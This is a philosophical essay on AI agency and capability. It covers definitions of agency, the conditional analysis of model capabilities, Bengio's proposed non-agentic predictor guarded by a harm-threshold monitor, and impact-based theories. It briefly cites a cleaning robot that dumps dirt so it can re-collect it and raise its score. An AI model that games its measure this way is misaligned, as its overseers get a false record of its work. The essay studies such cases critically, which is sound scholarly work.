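# Agency and capability in artificial systems: must an agent perceive and evaluate its own effects?

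## The question, its terms and seven test cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in healthy adult humans. Hardly anyone doubts that such people are agents, so the usual problem has been to tell which of their movements are actions. Wong (2025) points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that with artificial systems, we have to ask whether a machine can act at all before asking whether some stretch of its behaviour is an action.

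Suppose a program labels medical scans for a chain of hospitals. Its labels go to doctors, and because of them thousands of patients over a year start treatment earlier or later than they otherwise would, or not at all. If "impact" means any difference a system makes to the world or to people, intended or not, the program has a large impact. It may also be very capable, in that it reliably labels clear scans correctly. But nothing in it registers whether a patient recovered or died. Is it an agent?

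Someone impressed by the thousands of patients may say yes. Someone else will say that an agent must perceive and evaluate its own impacts. This requirement combines several conditions, and a machine can meet some of them while failing others. The word "agent" also has more than one established use, and the program trivially qualifies in the loosest of them.

### Three uses of "agent"

In the loosest, causal sense, an agent is anything that affects something else. Hyman defends this use in *Three Fallacies about Action*. To act is to cause some kind of change, which the agent causes and the patient undergoes. Soap is a cleansing agent, the sun melts butter, and the wind bends a branch. Hyman thinks this talk is literal, and argues that "grind" means the same whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds. If action as such involved intention, verbs of action would carry intention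 in their meaning, as "murder" does, and "grind" would not apply literally to a gizzard. Wong, by contrast, describes sceptics who treat talk of AI "doing things" as a figure of speech, like talk of volcanoes destroying villages and scarecrows frightening birds.

That seems right about the English language. It helps less with the scan-labelling program, because in this sense the scanner and the electric current that runs it are agents too. Hyman adds that "agent" and "patient" name roles, not kinds of being. A boxer, for example, is the agent when he lands a punch and the patient when he takes one. In the causal sense, something is an agent only in relation to a particular change.

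Computer scientists usually mean something narrower by "agent". In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig apply the word to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A program's sensory input may consist of keystrokes, file contents or network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying text. A function from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action completely describes its behaviour. Researchers often call such a function a policy. Even simple devices can qualify as agents. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

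An agent in this textbook sense must perceive, but it need not perceive its own effects. A program that perceives scans and outputs labels qualifies even if it never perceives what the labels did. The system need not evaluate its effects either. A designer chooses a performance measure, which scores the states the environment passes through. Russell and Norvig reject the agent's own opinion of its performance as the measure, since an agent could then achieve perfection by deluding itself.

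They also present the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help us understand the calculator. Wong reads the 2020 edition as starting from a bolder claim, which it does not defend, that artificial systems are agents. If the textbook notion is only an analyst's tool, its wide use in AI is no evidence that machines act in the way people do. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) observe that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. They find that recent definitions mainly add the ability to break a complex task into steps and carry them out with little supervision.

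Philosophers usually define an agent as a being capable of intentional action. This standard conception goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. The standard theory, which builds on Davidson, adds that an action is intentional when mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way. Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that, in Davidson's original version, the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and believes that this action has that property. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Many later philosophers add intentions, which they think desires and beliefs cannot replace.

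The words "in the right way" are needed because the right mental state can cause the right movement without the agent performing the action. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that he loses his hold, and the rope slips from him without his letting go of it.

Whether a machine could satisfy the standard theory depends on what a belief is. Daniel Dennett holds that it is proper to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so supports successful predictions, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to machine agents. Realists about the mind require internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can take the standard theory as an account of intentional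 agency only and allow more basic kinds of agency. A machine that failed the standard theory might then still be an agent of a more basic kind. It remains disputed how a system that does things differs from one through which things merely happen, and how much a system needs in order to count as doing things.

### Five requirements in one phrase

The phrase "perceive and evaluate its own impacts" covers at least five distinct abilities. They are, roughly from least to most demanding, responsiveness, outcome monitoring, an outcome model, outcome evaluation and reflective evaluation.

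A system is responsive if it would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this idea. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it found out that its customers cared more about price. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but only by accident, since the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

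Responsiveness depends on what a system would do under other conditions, so a system can have it while performing an act whose results it never sees. Outcome monitoring means that the system registers, during or after an actual act, what the act has brought about. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The sphex wasp does slightly better. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check, and comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will repeat this dozens of times. The wasp evidently registers where the caterpillar is, but it never learns that its plan is failing. Some monitoring can therefore exist without much responsiveness,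 so the five abilities do not form a simple sequence in which each requires the one before.

Outcome monitoring also differs from self-monitoring, in which a system registers its own internal states, abilities or errors. A program may track its remaining memory exactly but have no information about how its output affected anyone.

An outcome model is an internal representation of what the available acts would bring about. Miehling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car, which models how steering and braking will change its position and speed. A system uses the model to plan before it acts, and could do this with an excellent model without ever checking the result. It is also possible for a system to check every result without being able to predict any of them.

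Outcome evaluation adds judgment. It means ranking actual or predicted outcomes by some standard and adjusting conduct accordingly. The standard may be bad. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning robot whose designer scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. The robot can maximise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A robot that chose its actions to maximise this score would be evaluating outcomes competently, but by a bad standard.

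In reflective evaluation, an agent evaluates its own motives or standards. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them. For example, a person can want not to be moved by a craving. Because Frankfurt used this capacity to distinguish persons from other agents, it is strange to require it of every agent. Still, people often have something like it in mind when they say that a machine "doesn't really judge" what it does.

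### Which impacts, and what "own" adds

The phrase is ambiguous in two other ways. First, it doesn't specify which impacts an agent must perceive. If an agent must perceive all of them, nobody is an agent, because anyone who moves a finger also moves air molecules without noticing. Davidson's *Agency* (1971) has no such requirement. In his example, a man moves his finger, flicks a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler. The man does all of these things, although he may never learn that there was a prowler. He is the agent because what he does is intentional under at least one description, such as "flicking the switch".

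Davidson makes the same point by distinguishing three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may spill it on purpose. He may deliberately empty the cup, believing it holds tea. Because he meant to empty the cup, spilling the coffee is still his action, though he did not intend to spill coffee. Or someone may jiggle his hand, in which case the spill is not his action.

The scan-labelling program does not know what happened to the patients, but that is no better reason to deny that it is an agent than the man's ignorance of the prowler is to deny that he is one. A sensible requirement would cover only the effects a system aims at. To apply it here, we need to know whether the program aims at the right label, a healthy patient, or nothing.

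"Own" can mean two things here. It may mean that the system recognises itself as the cause of an effect. A temperature sensor's reading alone does not show what caused a change, because it is the same whether the heater or the afternoon sun warmed the room. "Own" may also mean that the system evaluates effects by a standard that belongs to it. Miehling and colleagues draw this distinction by separating autonomy in means, finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, generating the goal. Wong reports a biological version, in which a system's goals are its own because pursuing them helps to keep it alive. The cleaning robot, with its designer's score, might recognise every change it makes to the floor and still have no standard of its own on either of these accounts.

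### The exclusion argument

With these terms in place, the case against the program can take the form of an argument:

1. Agents do things; they do not merely cause them.
2. A system does something only if an end guides its behaviour.
3. An end guides a system's behaviour only if the system registers the effects of that behaviour and judges them against the end.
4. This machine neither registers nor judges its effects.
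5. Therefore this machine is not an agent.

Being an agent means having the capacity to act, and a sleeping person keeps that capacity. Premise 4 must therefore mean that the machine cannot register and judge, not just that it isn't currently doing so.

A pair of cases in Davidson's essay supports premise 1. In the first, a naval officer presses a button that he thinks will summon a steward with tea. It fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, so the officer sank the *Bismarck*. In the second, a wave throws him against the same button and the ship sinks just as before, but he is not the agent of its sinking. The impact is the same in both cases and he acted only in the first, so impact cannot be what makes the difference. Hyman would dispute the premise because he holds that causing a change is acting, but even someone who uses "acting" this broadly needs another word for what distinguishes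 the two cases.

Premise 2 draws on Frankfurt's later work. In a 1978 paper quoted by Di Nucci, Frankfurt held that movements are actions when the agent guides them as they occur, whatever caused them. Such guidance need not involve sophisticated thought. In Frankfurt's example, recounted in an archived Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a spider crossing a table directly controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. Some philosophers reject the premise because they hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention.

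Frankfurt also gives Premise 3 some support, though not enough. He wrote that behaviour is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to intervene. A driver who could not detect a drift towards the ditch could not correct it, so some detection of effects does seem necessary. The only judgement the example requires is whether the car is on course; the driver need not evaluate the journey itself.

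The argument is valid only if "registers and judges" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4, but its meaning can easily shift between them. Premise 3 is most plausible when it concerns the effect a system aims at and requires little more than readiness to make corrections. Premise 4 is most obviously true when it concerns distant effects, such as what became of the patients, or judging in the reflective sense. Someone who reads each premise in its most plausible way will accept both and draw a conclusion that does not follow.

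### Seven test cases

Seven systems, from the inert to the elaborate, put pressure on different parts of the argument:

- An asteroid strikes a planet and changes its surface for good.
- A die, rolled by someone who cannot choose between two jobs, settles which one she takes.
- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.
- A bacterium swims towards food, and by feeding keeps itself in existence.
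- A diagnostic image classifier, like the hospital program, assigns each scan a label; no label affects which scan comes next.
- A chess program searches ahead through the positions its moves could lead to, scores them, and plays the move with the best score.
- A language-model agent, which is a large language model running in a loop with tools, memory and a task, edits the files of a software project, runs the project's tests and receives the results as input for its next step.

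## What a capability is, and how it differs from agency

The scan-labelling program can label clear scans correctly, but "can" has more than one meaning. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, borrows a case from the philosopher Ann Whittle in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches helplessly as a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim, since he knows how and his body is up to it, but he lacks the specific ability to swim here and now, which is why nobody would blame him for not saving the child.

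General abilities also depend on conditions, though speakers rarely state them. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack, but no single set of conditions lets both do it, so a general ability can't simply be what someone manages under normal conditions. When a woman asks whether her frail father can walk to the car, she means along a short, flat driveway, not up a steep hill in the heat. Kittle thinks the speaker's intentions determine which conditions count. A claim about what a machine can do is therefore incomplete unless the conditions are stated.

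A capability also differs from performance on one occasion. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing capability from one wrong answer, because ambiguous wording or a fault in the marking software may explain the error. One right answer doesn't prove a capability either, since a program that ignores its input and prints random text will eventually answer any given question correctly.

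### The conditional analysis

That random program comes from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. Roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

In the task of adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the output is their sum, here 57. A tester has to turn the query into text so that a language model can process it, perhaps "What is 23 + 34?" The wording is one of the background conditions. Others include how the software splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model works with, and how it picks each new token from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin identify the model itself with the function that its parameters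 and architecture compute. They regard this as a convention, and would treat the model and its surrounding software together as a new model if the software became very elaborate.

They think most practitioners work with a simpler analysis, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. But a model can meet this standard by coincidence. If someone told a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asked for 23 + 34, it would give the right answer without adding. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Researchers found that crude shortcuts largely explained its score, such as answering "yes" whenever the statements shared enough words. The model did worse on examples they built so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

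Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. In their shorthand, a model "tries" to do X when its output is best explained by that output's being directed at doing X. A model can do X if there are background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries.

They also offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, but not when the tester alters something irrelevant. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model following the order to print 57 fails because it prints 57 whatever the numbers are. A model that adds badly can still pass, so a model can try to add and fail. The tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures the success rate among the rest. If few attempts remain, the result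 is weak evidence.

The analysis also covers a machine version of Ben's ropes. Many commercial chatbots run behind filters that block harmful text. If a filter caught all hate speech, the model would still have the general ability to write it, but the model and filter together could not produce any.

### Does "trying" bring in agency?

Trying sounds like something only an agent does. Kittle uses this point to object to analyses that explain what a person can do by what they would do if they tried. On the usual account, trying to swim is the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a mental event that comes before it. These analyses therefore include acting in their explanation of ability.

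In an example from Keith Lehrer, Larry has such a pathological aversion to red candy that he cannot try to take a piece, though he would succeed if he tried. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, which seems false. We could require that he be able to try, but if trying is an action, this requirement relies on the notion of ability we wanted to explain. Kittle also points out that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to do anything.

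Harding and Sharadin face a version of Larry's case. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust a model towards outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech, not whether it would succeed if it tried. But if the method worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability. To repair this, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, as measured by the probability it gives to outputs that would count as performing the action. A probability doesn't presuppose acting, so Kittle's charge of circularity has less force here than for people. The repair doesn't address the case of asteroids, but Harding and Sharadin only set out to analyse the abilities of machine-learning models.

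They also say that their account is neutral on whether models are agents, and that it doesn't depend on the word "trying". But it may not be neutral. The exclusion argument's second premise was that a system does something only if an end guides its behaviour, and their account refers to outputs "directed at" a task. Someone could therefore take passing the test as proof that an end is guiding the model.

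A pocket calculator passes the behavioural test for "trying" to add. Its display changes when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not when the order of the numbers is reversed. In this thin sense, the calculator tries to add. The test varies the question and checks the answer, but it doesn't vary the answer's effects, so it cannot show whether the system responds to them. Harding and Sharadin allow that the best explanation of an output may depend on what happens inside the model. If that explanation had to cite something like an intention, trying would again involve agency, but then passing the behavioural test would not be enough to establish it.

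### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we test a model on the same 100 sums with two different prompts. The first prompt contains only the sum, such as "23 + 34 =", and the model gets 41 right. It often continues the text as if it were a worksheet, printing more sums instead of an answer. The second prompt puts two solved examples before each sum, and the model gets 97 right.

| | Bare sum | Two solved examples first |
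|---|---|---|
| Sums set | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs that were attempts to add | 45 | 100 |
| Correct answers among the attempts | 41 | 97 |
| Success rate when trying | 91% | 97% |

Most of the difference comes from how often the model tried. It could instead have come from a higher success rate when trying. If all 100 outputs were attempts under both prompts, and the second prompt told the model to write out its working, that rate would have risen from 41% to 97%. Harding and Sharadin think that solved examples help partly by getting a model to try the right task, and that asking for step-by-step working helps by raising its success rate when it tries.

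Both tests used the same model with the same parameters. If 97% is reliable enough, the model can add two-digit numbers, and the score of 41% was due to the first prompt. This assumes that the second prompt did not reveal the answers and that the model had not memorised these sums. The tester can check this with new sums.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires more than one good prompt. It defines a capability as present only if average performance over a range of prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A model whose score drops from 97 to 41 after a slight rewording would fail this test. The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need further training. These definitions suit different purposes. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what the best prompt can extract, while a shopkeeper whose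 till always uses the bare sum should care about the score for that wording.

None of this shows whether the model is an agent. A calculator would get all 100 sums right, and a child might get 41. Changing the prompt did not affect what happened to the answers afterwards, or whether the model could find out. A score is evidence about agency only if the task requires something that agency involves, as staying upright while someone shoves you might.

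### Separating the two

The calculator and the image classifier are capable, though they do not seem to be agents. The classifier may label scans better than any doctor. But if its labels began to harm patients, it would keep giving the same labels to the same scans until someone retrained it or switched it off.

The bacterium can do very little. It swims, senses whether food is becoming more or less concentrated, and changes direction more often when the concentration is falling. But its movements affect what it senses next, which in turn affects how it moves, so it has a better claim than the classifier to be an agent. Anyone who thinks agents need beliefs and desires will reject this example, but can use a toddler reaching for a cup instead.

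A system can be capable without having any agency, but an agent must have the general ability to do something, because agency is itself a capacity. Ben still has that ability while he is tied up.

### Does general capability need an agent?

The machines in these examples have capability without agency, but they each do only a narrow range of tasks. Perhaps only an agent could do a very wide range of difficult things. A scientist, for example, has to choose experiments, notice when one has gone wrong and change the plan, and it is hard to see how anything could do this without pursuing a goal.

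*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a highly capable system that is not an agent. The paper divides agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal, as a chess program prefers winning. According to the paper, a language model trained only to model human text has no such preference, although companies usually give it goals through further training.

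The proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to act on the world. One part would generate theories about what causes the data. The other would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. It would not carry goals from one question to the next.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal, in which training is supposed to keep goals out by never rewarding a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The system may still predict the effects of its own predictions. For instance, it could take into account that an election forecast can change how people vote, but it should not choose a forecast because of that effect. In the terms used here, it would have an outcome model that covers its own outputs, but it would not rank the outcomes.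 If this worked, it would show that a system can represent its own effects without being an agent.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that competitive AI must be active, running experiments, gathering information and adapting as it goes. They reply that the part that acts can be separate from the part that predicts. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, would call tools and decide what to do. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to cause harm, and block any action whose estimate exceeded a threshold.

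This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge and goals must sit in the same component, but a weaker reply to the original objection, because the whole system now acts and checks predicted outcomes against a standard. The 2025 paper accepts that people could build an agent with the predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do, carrying out the answers, and feeding in what happens next. So turning a very capable predictor into an agent might take only a short program, though that program would still add something the predictor lacked.

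It is still unknown whether the predictor alone could match a goal-pursuing system, because the 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm, and leaves the design of tool-using agents for later. A theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world does not settle the question, because it assumes the system is already an agent.

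The definition of goal-directedness also gives odd results for classifiers. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but that one which artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. A hospital might well want such a weighting, because missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. It seems more natural to attribute the preference to the hospital, since the classifier would give the same labels even if nobody acted on them.

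### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes current AI in nearly the opposite words. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (March 2023), he wrote of language models such as ChatGPT, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." In his view, these models work statistically on the form of text without thinking, reasoning or understanding, yet they act successfully and can learn to do better. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a different or better one. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, likewise describes AI systems as solving problems and having serious consequences without any understanding or intention.

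Bengio's group hopes for AI that is intelligent but has no agency, whereas Floridi sees AI as a form of agency that lacks intelligence. They disagree less than this suggests. Both say reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, helped give chatbots whatever agency they have. Bengio's group would not call ChatGPT a Scientist AI, and Floridi does not argue that a system without goals is impossible.

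Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Bengio and colleagues count learning and drawing inferences as intelligence, while Floridi reserves the word for something that involves understanding. Striano says of Floridi's claim, in *Can artificial agents act?*, that whether solving problems is the same as being intelligent probably depends on how we define intelligence. Definitions of agency vary too. Floridi's does not require intention, and *From AI to Octopi and Back* recounts that his earlier paper with J. W. Sanders used the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. Wong lists Floridi among writers who simply assume that artificial systems can act.

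Bengio's group and Floridi have one disagreement that is not just verbal. The group thinks that language models show some general intelligence and can reason, whereas Floridi denies that they reason at all. As evidence, Floridi cited failures at simple arithmetic and a chatbot that could not name "Laura's mother's only daughter". Such mistakes are poor evidence now that models solve far harder problems, so the claim has to rest on how models arrive at their answers. Even if Floridi is right that models don't reason, it wouldn't follow that they are agents. The sea wave comparison shows only that a system that learns differs from one that doesn't, and a classifier also learns during training.

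### A theory with five requirements

A more demanding theory appeared in September 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, holds that an agent needs all of the following, at least in part:

- perception, which supplies the situation;
- intent, which holds what the system is committed to;
- affective-conative inference, which weighs what matters now in light of those commitments;
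- constraint, which sets what the system may do;
- feedback, which revises the other four in light of what follows.

A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, "however capable it is otherwise". Ferreira also argues that combining the right components is not enough, because they must organise behaviour over time. A personal assistant might notice a critical work warning, a health alert and a burst of family messages, and handle each competently. But if it interrupts its user three times, or starts with the wrong one, it has failed to judge what matters.

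This sharply separates agency from capability. Lack of feedback is enough to disqualify the classifier as an agent, because the consequences of its labels don't change what it does next. But the theory includes feedback in its definition of agency, so it can't independently support the exclusion argument's claim that agents must register and judge their effects. Ferreira reports no experiments and offers the theory mainly as a guide to designing and assessing assistants. Requiring constraint makes sense for that purpose, because an assistant should respect the limits of its authority. It is less clear why Frankfurt's spider, which crosses the table with no notion of what it may do, should have to meet the same condition. If the limits of its body count as constraint, the spider meets the condition, but so does every machine.

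## Can consequences or outward behaviour alone make a machine an agent?

Ferreira puts everything that agency requires inside the agent, but some philosophers look mainly outside it. On the impact view, a thing is an agent because of the difference it makes to people. On the behavioural view, it is an agent because of how it behaves, as described by an observer who has first specified what to look at. Neither view requires a machine to register its effects, let alone judge them. If the impact view is right, the exclusion argument fails at its first premise, that agents do things rather than merely cause them. If the behavioural view is right, the argument fails at its second premise, that a system does something only if an end guides its behaviour.

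### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh, a philosopher of technology, proposed in 2024 that agents are simply things that have an impact, in a restricted sense of "impact". The proposal grew out of doubts about human oversight. Policies such as the EU's AI Act require people to supervise certain automated systems, and defenders of these policies usually assume that people contribute rational thought, an understanding of context and value judgement. Soltanzadeh calls this a capacity-based view of agency, which holds that something is an agent because of its internal capacities, whether or not it ever uses them.

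Soltanzadeh thinks this is a poor guide to how people and machines work together. A doctor reading an ultrasound image may reach a judgement that neither doctor nor machine could have reached alone, which makes it hard to follow a rule that every outcome must trace back to a human being. Machines can also weaken the abilities that oversight relies on, because people tend to trust an automatic decision over their own senses and lose skills they have handed over to a machine. An operator who can stay alert and step in sensibly can also get tired or frightened, so we can't predict what she will do just from knowing that she has the capacities of an agent.

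These are good reasons to doubt that human supervision makes a machine safe, but weaker reasons to change the definition of an agent, because a tired operator who approves a bad decision has still approved it. Soltanzadeh accepts that the capacity-based view works well for human rights, which people have whatever their place in society, and rejects it only for explaining and governing the use of technology.

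If every impact made something an agent, many things would be agents that nobody had any reason to talk about. Soltanzadeh gives the example of a small asteroid that strikes a planet outside the Milky Way. On a capacity-based theory, the asteroid isn't an agent because it has no beliefs or goals. Soltanzadeh excludes it for a different reason, which is that an impact counts only if the people attributing agency experience it and are influenced by it. This draws on the pragmatism of William James and John Dewey, in which reality consists of what plays a part in someone's experience and activities. The distant asteroid plays no part in anyone's experience or activities, so it isn't an agent. It apparently would be one if it were heading for Earth and people were evacuating a coast because of it.

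The test also excludes an alien hermit who spends its whole life on a remote planet contemplating its solitude. Even if the hermit has every capacity a philosopher could ask for, it is not an agent, because it has no place in human affairs. By the same test, a die is an agent while someone is using it to decide where to go, whom to meet or which of two jobs to take.

This makes agency depend on the people who attribute it, but they can't make a lamp an agent just by calling it one. The lamp would have to play some role in what they decide or do. A machine's role can change even if the machine doesn't. Suppose one doctor disregards a patient's ultrasound images and reaches a diagnosis from blood tests and X-rays, while a second doctor relies on the images. The machine produces the same images both times, but Soltanzadeh counts it as an agent only in the second case. By this reasoning, the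 scan-labelling program is an agent wherever doctors act on its labels, but not in a hospital that files them unread.

### Six channels and degrees of agency

Things can affect the work of a group of people and machines in different ways, which Soltanzadeh calls channels of impact. An air-defence unit can illustrate all six:

- **Goal setting:** the commander decides that the unit should destroy an incoming object.
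- **Sensation:** the radar and its operator gather information about the object.
- **Evaluation:** an expert or an algorithm processes the information and identifies a threat.
- **Action:** a missile destroys the object.
- **Design:** engineers determine what the equipment can do and how operators must work with it.
- **Regulation:** commanders and lawmakers set rules that affect what the unit decides.

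Evaluation is only one way of having an influence here, and agency doesn't require it, since the missile qualifies through action alone. The word also has a different meaning here than in "perceive and evaluate its own impacts". An algorithm that marks cells as cancerous evaluates a scan, but it doesn't evaluate the effects of marking them.

More impact means more agency. In a group of tourists, the bossy one who usually gets his way has more agency than the others. People have traditionally ranked setting goals above the other ways of having an impact, which puts the commander above the soldier and the weapon. Soltanzadeh thinks AI can reverse this order. If a specialist simply follows a program's diagnosis, the program has more agency than the specialist, even though the specialist officially makes the decision.

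Other writers had already linked agency to making a difference. The best known is the sociologist Bruno Latour, who holds that a speed bump can enforce the same rule about driving slowly as a police officer. In Latour's view, people never act alone, because every action comes from a network of people and things. Soltanzadeh objects to theories that assign agency only to the whole network. Under such theories, the radar and its operator would lose their agency to the military unit, the unit to the army, and the army to its alliance, until the only agent left was too large to be worth discussing. Courts also need individuals they can hold liable. Soltanzadeh therefore allows agents at every level, so the radar, its operator, the pair and the whole unit can all be agents at once.

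### Does an agent need an audience?

It is odd for a machine's status as an agent to depend so heavily on how people respond to its output. Suppose the doctor who ignored the ultrasound images finds them in a file a month later and changes the treatment. If the hospital has scrapped the machine by then, did the machine become an agent after it was gone? Soltanzadeh accepts that agency shifts with context, and could reply that only the stored images are agents now. Either way, a buyer can't use the concept to learn what the machine itself is like.

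It is also unclear whether people must notice a machine's influence for it to count as an agent. Soltanzadeh writes that "an agent is an agent because it is perceived as an agent", but also that it must play a role in people's decisions and actions. An algorithm that quietly changes which news stories people see may influence millions who have never heard of it. If agency requires perception, the algorithm becomes an agent only when someone exposes it, which makes the theory less useful to the regulators it is meant to help. If influence is enough, anything that affects people is an agent, whether or not they notice it. That seems the better reading, but it means that the attributors' point of view matters little.

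The account has a harsher result for people. Soltanzadeh describes a technician whose ideas about responsible product development are disregarded at one company and taken seriously at another. She performs similarly at both, but her status as an agent differs. Yet at the first company she still worked out her ideas and chose to raise them. If she complains that her managers made her efforts useless, she assumes that she was doing something they could ignore. Soltanzadeh can reply that the technician's rights don't depend on her impact, since they rest on her capacities. But then we also need the capacity-based concept of agency, which is the one that fits her complaint.

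Soltanzadeh may also have merely renamed causal importance. In Davidson's example, the *Bismarck* sinks whether the officer presses the button to order tea or a wave throws him against it. Soltanzadeh could distinguish the two cases by channel, since the officer sets a goal only when he tries to order tea. But setting a goal means forming an intention, which is the kind of capacity the account was supposed to do without.

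Soltanzadeh defends the account as conceptual engineering, which means redesigning a concept for a purpose, in this case governing technology. On this defence, the account was never meant to reveal what agency really is. It does partly serve its purpose. A regulator who asked only whether the scan-labelling program had intentions would overlook its power, and might be satisfied with a doctor's signature even if the doctor signed whatever the program produced. The regulator would discover this problem by asking where the influence lies.

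However, "influence" would reveal it just as well. "Agent" also implies that something guided its own conduct or should be held responsible for it, and Soltanzadeh commits to neither. The new usage may still be convenient, but redefining a word can't refute the exclusion argument, which is about the difference between doing something and merely causing it.

### Moor's four classes of ethical machine

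The philosopher James Moor used "agent" almost as broadly for the lowest class on a scale he introduced in 2006 and restated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). This class contains ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it encourages its owner to be on time for appointments.

Moor's more serious example, the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, shows how hard it can be to establish an impact. The robots reduced the need to exploit children as riders, but according to a University of Oxford case study (2017), it is difficult to monitor exactly what effect the robots have had. The robots don't have to detect their own effects, but if impact determines their class, someone has to establish that impact before we can classify them.

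In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor also imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It has good effects until 2000, when it starts treating new dates as earlier than old ones and has bad effects. Moor calls it an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one from then on. The program's code stays the same, so, as with the ultrasound machine, a change in the surroundings is enough to change the label.

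The next class contains implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, usually for safety or security. For example, cash machines check that an account has enough money, and aircraft devices warn pilots when they are near the ground. A computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an implicit unethical agent. Explicit ethical agents identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. A disaster-relief robot, for instance, might have to decide whom to help first. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

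Moor adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. His scale ranks machines by how much ethical judgement they exercise, regardless of whether they monitor outcomes. A relief robot that weighed every principle carefully and sent out supplies, but never learned whether they arrived, would still rank above an implicit agent that checked every result.

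Moor defines ethical impact agents as agents whose actions have ethical consequences, so he assumes that they are agents rather than arguing that the consequences make them so. His example of the watch suggests that he required little for something to count as an agent. He was interested in explicit agents because he thought that merely implicit ones were too modest a goal.

### Brey's moral factors

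We could keep Moor's observation about watches and drop the word "agent". Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, proposes this for technological artefacts in general. He agrees with Latour that they are not morally neutral. Speed bumps make people drive more safely. A computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random is less just than one that treats all users equally, even if it doesn't change how anyone behaves.

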